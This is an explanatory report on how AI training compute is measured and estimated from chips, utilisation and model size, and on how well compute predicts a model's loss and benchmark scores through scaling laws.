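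A chip may fall short of its advertised peak speed even on a job that should reach it. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), a system for training on consumer GPUs, an Nvidia L40S card multiplied matrices with 16,384 rows at about 270 TF, three quarters of its advertised 362 TF. Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer reached about 70 percent of its peak. An RTX 4090 reached 103 percent and an RTX 5060 Ti 108 percent, probably because they ran above their listed clock speeds.

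### Memory capacity and the number of chips

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. A common recipe uses 16 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust the parameter
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that steer the adjustments

Training a 70-billion-parameter model then takes 1,120 GB of memory, which fills 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s before the software has stored any intermediate results. Running the same model takes only 140 GB.

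A model can also need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open model from Reflection, an American AI company. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion on any one token. At 16 bytes each, the parameters would need about 8 TB, the memory of 100 H100s, but Beam does only as much arithmetic per token as a model about a twentieth of its size.

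### Communication and idle time

When developers split a model across chips, the chips have to exchange results over links that are much slower than memory. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a cluster of H100 servers in which each GPU can send 450 GB a second to the others in its server, but the network adapters between servers, one per GPU, carry only 50 GB a second each. The H100's memory is 67 times as fast as one of these adapters.

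The roofline rule also applies to the network. Dividing 989 trillion operations per second by 50 billion bytes per second gives roughly 20,000, so a chip must do about 20,000 operations for every byte it sends to another server, or the network will limit its speed. Developers therefore keep the chips that exchange the most data close together and schedule transfers to overlap with computation.

Training speed depends on the distance between GPUs as well as on bandwidth. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a network that joins several buildings. The delay is 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones of one building and 30 times as long between buildings. Poor placement can slow training even on a good network. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning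 servers at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make training two to three times slower.

Some idle time comes from the order of the work. In pipeline parallelism, developers place successive layers of the model on successive groups of chips, as on an assembly line, and feed the data through in small batches. The last group has nothing to do at the start, and the first has nothing to do while the final batch passes down the line. With p groups and m batches, the job takes m + p − 1 turns, of which each group works for m:

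idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four groups and 12 batches, the idle share is 3 ÷ 15, or 20 percent, in the middle of the 15 to 25 percent that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives for four groups. Cutting the same data into more batches lowers the idle share but makes each batch smaller, which reduces the operations per byte. According to the guide, communication takes a further 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs.

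Data movement may eventually limit the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it becomes an obstacle beyond about 2×10^28 FLOP, 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Failures and restarts

In most large training runs every GPU has to be working for any of them to make progress. When one fails, the software stops the whole job and reloads the last saved copy of the model. Meta's experience suggests that these interruptions waste little training time at 32,000 GPUs and a great deal at 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on productive training. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, and the most common cause was the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

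With 100,000 GPUs, a failure came every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10 minutes. That left as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent. Restarts had become slower because the software must reconnect all the GPUs, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Failures had also become more frequent than the cluster's size alone would suggest. At the smaller job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would fail about every 50 minutes.

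To limit the damage from failures, Meta divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80 percent. In tests on 256 GPUs, Meta found no significant harm to the finished model, though it had to extrapolate from those tests to the full size.

Beam's training shows that a much smaller cluster can lose as much. Reflection trained it on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, during which the job recovered from interruptions 103 times and productive training took up 77.0 percent of the time. About 1.7 of the lost days went to other uses of the cluster. After a restart, the job also took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed, so a typical interruption wasted about an hour. For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched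 the job with a set of fixes, and productive time rose to 92.3 percent, so engineering experience made more difference here than the number of chips.

### Utilisation in practice

Developers usually report utilisation as "model FLOPs utilisation", which they calculate from the speed at which a run gets through its training text:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak speed

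The count of operations per token includes only those the model needs. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and the standard measure of utilisation excludes this repeated work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter video model on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips achieved 26 percent utilisation by the standard measure. Counting the repeated work raised the figure to 33 percent, close to the 34 percent indicated by the chips' counters.

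The runs in the table below differ widely in size and purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a safety study of language models trained on filtered text, and *Mecellem Models* (2026) covers small models for Turkish law. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports speed tests of Nvidia's training software on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) presents a training system for mixture-of-experts models on very large clusters. The figure for xAI comes from an article in The Information, which cites a person who saw an internal memo.

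| Source | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models* | 1,024 H100s | ≈37% of the 16-bit peak, ≈19% of the 8-bit peak |
| *BaGuaLu-2* | 128 to 12,288 GPUs | 32.9% on average |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 B300s | 21% when running steadily, 18% with slow restarts |
| *Mecellem Models* | up to 400 H100s | 19–21% |
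| The Information, on xAI | about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs | about 11% |

The number of chips explains little of this variation. *BaGuaLu-2* reports no loss of performance up to 12,288 GPUs, while the Turkish models reached only about 20 percent on a few hundred, perhaps because a small model gives each chip too little work. The xAI figure may also cover more than a single run, since the article attributes low utilisation partly to GPUs being used in bursts and sitting idle while researchers study their results. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11 percent was very poor, but that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent.

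Utilisation has not risen steadily either. In 2022 Google reported 46 percent for its PaLM model and calculated 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Mixture-of-experts models have since become common, and they need more memory and communication for the same amount of arithmetic. Chips' peaks have also risen, so a newer chip can do more computation per second even at lower utilisation. Beam's chips each attained about 470 TF, which is 21 percent of their 16-bit peak of 2,250 TF. An H100 attains 396 TF at 40 percent, the utilisation that engineers often aim for.

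The choice of peak can change the utilisation percentage by a factor of two. DeepSeek-V3 trained at 368 TF per H100 in the Megatron Core tests, partly in 8-bit arithmetic, so either the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak could be the denominator. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) says that differences in chips, networks, models and software prevent a fair comparison between its speeds and those of the Megatron Core team. Utilisation figures are most useful for estimating a run's computation from its hardware, and much less useful for ranking developers.

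### Two formulas for training compute

Anyone who knows the hardware behind a run can calculate its training compute directly:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

If productive time took up only part of the run, its share is a further factor. The alternative uses the model and its training text, and needs no information about hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

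*The Hitchhiker's Guide* explains the 6. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. The software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used on each token.

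The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares a token with others in the text. Attention adds roughly 12 × layers × width × text length operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Attention was about 2 percent of the total in Beam's main training run, but its share grows with the length of the text.

Beam is a rare case in which the developer published enough to try both methods. The calculation below uses the 18 percent utilisation that includes slow restarts, and it assumes that the 21.9-day run covered all 23.8 trillion training tokens:

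from the model: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

from the hardware: 6,144 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.18 × 1.89 million seconds × 0.77 ≈ 3.6×10^24 FLOP

The results are within 10 percent of each other. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run, and assumed 40 percent utilisation with no lost time, would have estimated about 10^25 FLOP, which is three times too high.

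Both calculations cover only pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. This stage used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or 294,000 GPU-days, compared with 135,000 for pretraining. Generating the attempts takes much of that time and often runs far below peak speed, so we can't convert these GPU-days into FLOP at the pretraining rate. But a figure for Beam's training compute that covers only pretraining leaves out the stage that used most of the GPU-days.

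Utilisation also affects which designs are worth building. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts designs by the hardware time they consume, calculated by dividing a model's training compute by utilisation and the share of productive time. For training compute up to about 10^22 FLOP, one design needed fewer FLOP than a second design to reach the same error. But the second design got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware because it kept the chips busier.

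### A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak:

100,000 × 989×10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

That is about three fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and, by the parameter formula, enough to train a model that uses a trillion parameters per token on 51 trillion tokens.

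The result assumes that every chip works on this one run throughout and that the 40 percent utilisation already accounts for failures. If the 40 percent covered only productive hours, the total would fall to 1.4×10^26 FLOP with Meta's 44 percent productive time at this scale, or to 2.5×10^26 with the 80 percent Meta reached using its new method. Utilisation has a larger effect. The same chips would deliver 0.8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at the 11 percent reported for xAI, and 4.3×10^26 at the 56 percent in *Deep Ignorance*.

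Other machines would take very different times to do the same 3.1×10^26 operations:

| Machine | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (1.5 million H100-equivalents) | 593 EF, 40% of peak | 6 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 39.6 EF, 40% of peak | 90 days |
| LineShine | 7.92 EF, its HPL-MxP result | ≈450 days |
| LineShine | 1.54 EF, its reported training speed | ≈6.3 years |
| One RTX 5090 | 84 TF, 40% of peak | ≈116,000 years |

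The time for the gaming card is based on arithmetic alone. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which is the memory of 500 such cards, so one card could not do the run in the ordinary way.

The 450-day estimate for LineShine is optimistic. TOP500 (2026) lists a mixed-precision result that is 72 percent of the machine's 16-bit peak. That is a higher share than any training run described above achieved, because solving one large system of equations suits a supercomputer better than training does. The 6.3-year estimate may be too pessimistic, since the Earth-observation model may have used only part of the machine. LineShine, the most powerful supercomputer on the public ranking, would therefore need roughly one to six years for a job that 100,000 H100s could finish in three months.

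### Training over the internet

Gaming cards far outnumber the H100s in any data centre, so their owners might be able to train a large model together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that small groups have trained models together over the internet, using about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models. The three biggest pretraining runs it found, at between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, were INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B from Nous Research, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research.

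Bandwidth is the main obstacle. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times less than a data-centre adapter. In the simplest method, each participant holds the whole model and exchanges an adjustment for every parameter after every batch. Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take 8 days for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last 5,000 years.

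The groups got around this by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated changes, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. Participants can also send each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used 100 steps and 8-bit numbers. Its contributors computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged results for 7, so communication took only about 16 percent of the time.

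However, splitting training among separate participants makes the computation less effective. Going from one participant to eight affects the model as much as dividing its training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that if that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

The largest active network Epoch AI found, Templar, ran at about 9×10^17 FLOP/s in December 2025 and was training a model with 72 billion parameters. At that speed, the 90-day run above would take almost 11 years, even ignoring the loss of effectiveness. Internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers, but it started from a tiny base. Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible but doubts that the networks will gather enough machines to catch up this decade.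 It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and once reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days at that speed, a network could complete about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifteenth of the 90-day run.

### Who uses the hardware, and for what

The 90-day calculation assigns all the chips to one model, but a company can never use all its hardware that way. The company that owns the chips may not be the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of its first Colossus site to Anthropic. A forecaster who credited each company with the data centres it owns would count that site for xAI instead of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 5 million H100-equivalents. About half of Google's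 capacity went to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shared the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Meta also runs recommendation systems on many of its chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each laboratory used, regardless of who owned it. The totals below are for December 2025 and include research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

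| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power. The estimate for OpenAI is better founded than most because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had to estimate how Google and Meta divide their chips internally. The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

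Only part of a laboratory's computing power goes to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development share went to experiments, in which staff try out methods and train smaller models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. If the pattern held at OpenAI in 2025, final training runs received less than a quarter of the total, or under about 435,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Several models may have shared that amount.

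If OpenAI used all its hardware for one 90-day training run at 40 percent utilisation, the run would use about 5×10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times the estimate for Grok 4. That figure could easily be ten times too high as an estimate for any model the company actually trained. Grok 4 has the largest training run with a public estimate, but it came from the laboratory with the least computing power of the five, so a company's total hardware can be a misleading guide to its models.

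### Estimates from outside

Few developers publish the training compute of their leading models, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, whose database many studies use, prefers to count operations from the model's size and training text. When it lacks those details, it works from the hardware, assuming utilisation of 30 to 50 percent for large runs if the developer gives no figure. For ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image-generating model, it knew only that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. Assuming a 16-bit peak of 125 TF and utilisation of 30 percent gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

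If even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves that relate scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute that would match the scores of the model in question. This can narrow the possibilities, but such estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because they already assume that it does. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of such tests.

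Estimates of training compute have wide margins of error. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if its 90 percent interval extends a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" if it extends a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if it extends a factor of 31. The top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. If two models' estimates differ only twofold, we can't tell which model used more compute, even when both estimates are confident.

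Epoch AI treats an unknown utilisation rate as a small uncertainty that still leaves an estimate in the "Confident" class, meaning within a factor of 3. This may be too generous for some recent models. Beam's utilisation, after accounting for lost time, was about 14 percent, less than half the low end of the assumed range. An estimate based on 40 percent would have been about 3 times too high.

Many recent closed models have no public estimate of their training computation. Epoch AI describes its data on closed models as limited after early 2025. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, even though Grok 4 was released in July 2025 and OpenAI alone quadrupled its computing power that year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in use by May 2026, therefore either took less computation than Grok 4 or has no published estimate, and the same is true of the models that Anthropic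 and Google DeepMind released in 2026. Some of these training runs were probably larger than Grok 4's, but nobody outside the companies can show it.

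## How training computation relates to test scores when the method is held fixed

A developer knows its own training compute and can train a series of models that differ only in scale. Under those conditions, compute predicts very well how accurately a model predicts ordinary text, but it predicts test scores less well. In recent studies, the predicted scores for a larger model using up to ten times as much compute are off by 2 to 6 points on average, and by much more on some individual tests.

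### Scaling laws for loss

Researchers measure a language model's error on text by its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 3, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5 percent, and at a loss of 2, about 14 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a simple formula, called a power law:

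L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant of about 2.7×10^28 FLOP. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The design of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower layers.

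Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results.

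The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

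The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which changes the data term by 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants are still uncertain, and B has a standard error of 1,293. Several combinations of constants fit the same points almost equally well, so the curve is less uncertain than any single constant.

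With the corrected constants, the formula gives the following losses for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The fourth column converts each loss to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters and tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Fall in loss from ten times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
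| 1.2×10^20 | 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.530 | 8.0% | — |
| 1.2×10^21 | 3.2 billion, 63 billion | 2.290 | 10.1% | 0.240 |
| 1.2×10^22 | 10 billion, 200 billion | 2.131 | 11.9% | 0.159 |
| 1.2×10^23 | 32 billion, 632 billion | 2.025 | 13.2% | 0.106 |
| 1.2×10^24 | 100 billion, 2 trillion | 1.955 | 14.2% | 0.070 |
| 1.2×10^25 | 316 billion, 6.3 trillion | 1.909 | 14.8% | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute improves the loss about two thirds as much as the previous one did. The first increase cuts the loss by 9.5 percent, close to the 11 percent in Kaplan's formula, and the last cuts it by only 2.4 percent. Kaplan's formula sets no minimum loss above zero, so it predicts the same percentage cut at every scale, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. The last three rows of the table are also beyond the scale of the models in the experiments.

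The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's results imply a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's imply increasing both by a factor of 3.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference to Kaplan's team extrapolating from the early stages of training, which favoured large models trained briefly.

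Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on how to split compute between model size and training text by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as Google DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, although a forecast based only on training compute would have given the two models equal scores. By the corrected formula, the better split helped roughly as much as doubling the compute would have.

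Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers now often deliberately train smaller models on more text because smaller models take less compute to run.

### The S-shaped step from loss to score

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. Test scores are closer to what they want to know, but a score can't fall below chance for long or rise above 100 percent. As compute grows, it therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve. In an invented example, a test with four choices per question has a chance score of 25 percent, and

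score = 25 + 75 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5x))

where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute past the middle of the curve:

| Compute, relative to the middle of the curve | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.8% | 28.6% | 38.7% | 62.5% | 86.3% | 96.4% |

The first tenfold increase in training computation adds less than 3 points to the test score, which is easy to mistake for noise, and the third adds 24. A developer with only the two smallest models could hardly predict when the larger increase would come.

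Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used past results from 36 model sizes across 11 architectures, so the method was only roughly fixed. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores, and checked the predictions against the stronger models' scores. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied language tasks. For overall scores, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 points on average, and the error grew as the gap in compute widened.

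Individual tasks were harder to predict than averages, which smooth out the jumps in separate tasks. Epoch AI predicted over half of the individual tasks with an error below 10 percent, but a minority had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. Even for an average, the amount of computation needed to reach a given score can be uncertain. Epoch AI's central forecast was that average BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80 percent at about 6×10^25 FLOP, but it was about 90 percent confident only at eight times that amount.

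### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Back-tests let researchers choose a method after seeing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which the company recorded its forecasts before training ended. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, fitted a power law with a floor to their loss on its internal code, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The largest of these smaller models used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

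OpenAI also forecast performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem:

−average of log(pass rate) = α ÷ C^k

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for four other groups as almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This accuracy is impressive over a thousandfold range of training computation, but the method needs smaller models that already solve each problem occasionally. It therefore could not have forecast performance on the hardest problems, which matter most for predicting what a new model will be able to do for the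 first time.

The GPT-4 Technical Report includes results on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems where larger models do worse. Scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden improvements are central to a long-running debate about whether scale makes models predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much, so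 a threshold measured on one developer's models may not hold for another's.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the major design change they had proposed. It was trained with 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about five times the compute of the largest earlier models.

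The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all n of its tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^n

If a model writes a five-digit answer with one token per digit, and independently gets each token right 50 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent per token, accuracy on the whole answer is 17 percent, and at 90 percent it is 59 percent. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. At 30 percent per token, accuracy is only 0.2 percent, so the model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

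"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule can make abilities seem to appear suddenly, using two arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family. When partly correct answers earned credit, performance rose smoothly with model size. When only fully correct answers counted but many more questions were added, the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

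Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. They also found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved well before the scores did, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. On classification, Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when they scored the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of its final choice.

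Their explanation accounts well for the arithmetic results, but forecasters still have a problem. A user who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with four of five digits right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one worth predicting. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of scoring rules but still reports abrupt changes in small models, using continuous measures of what happens inside them.

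### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

The same three critics, with a larger team, later found a problem that a better scoring rule does not fix. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how five model families answered each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rises reliably with compute, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each listed wrong answer.

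Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent. A larger model gives the right answer 4 percent and the same wrong answer 5 percent. The larger model is twice as likely to write the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

For about 90 percent of the questions in a school science set, compute correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the logarithm of the right answer's probability. That share fell to 40 percent when the score compared the right answer only with the listed alternatives, and fell further when it counted only whether the model's choice was correct. Switching to a continuous score, which had smoothed LaMDA's jumps, did not restore the correlation. A forecaster would also need to predict how the wrong answers' probabilities change, and a model's overall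 loss gives little information about them.

### Forecast errors in recent work

Developers can still get useful forecasts by fitting curves directly to scores. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They related accuracy Q, adjusted for guessing, to training compute C with a formula that has only two constants for each benchmark:

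−log(Q) = A ÷ C^α

A fit to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). The method held nearly everything else constant, including the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters. The fit also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so it gives little evidence about abilities that have yet to appear.

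Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting scores directly worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it, because errors compound across the two steps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the two-step method also discards information about particular skills, because it averages the loss over all tokens. The paper instead describes a neural network trained to extrapolate scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, 44 percent lower than with the usual S-curves.

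Longer extrapolations are possible for some tests that ask a model to write out its answer. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With less than that, the fitted constants became unreliable. At best, the error was about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 50 percent, that would mean a forecast of roughly 47 or 54 percent.

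### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

All these forecasts concern pretraining. Many recent models, including Reflection's Beam, also go through a long stage of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that covers this stage. They settled on an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

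R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely matched the results when extended to 100,000 GPU-hours. This tested only a doubling of compute, on problems from the same collection as the training problems. If a run is already near its ceiling, doubling the compute changes the score so little that almost any sensible curve would match the results.

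Different training recipes approached different score ceilings, and some that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curves, a developer without this fix could not reach 0.61 with any amount of hardware.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run is long enough to level off, so the paper fits a simpler formula to the earlier part of the curve. It also reports that a model's loss after pretraining predicted its performance after reinforcement learning well, and better than it predicted performance just before reinforcement learning began. This is encouraging for developers, since they know the loss before they pay for the later stage.

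Predictions of test scores are less reliable for subjects other than the one used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. On a planning task called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, while Gemma's fell. The researchers also used fitted curves to predict scores later in training, and found that the reliability of these predictions varied with the training data and the subject tested.

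### The developer's advantage over an outsider

A developer can forecast its next model's loss and test scores by training small versions with the same method, measuring their loss and scores, and extending the curves. It can reasonably expect to predict a test score to within several points if the small models already do better than chance on that test and compute increases tenfold. It has much less reason to be confident about a task that no small model can do, or about a new recipe for reinforcement learning.

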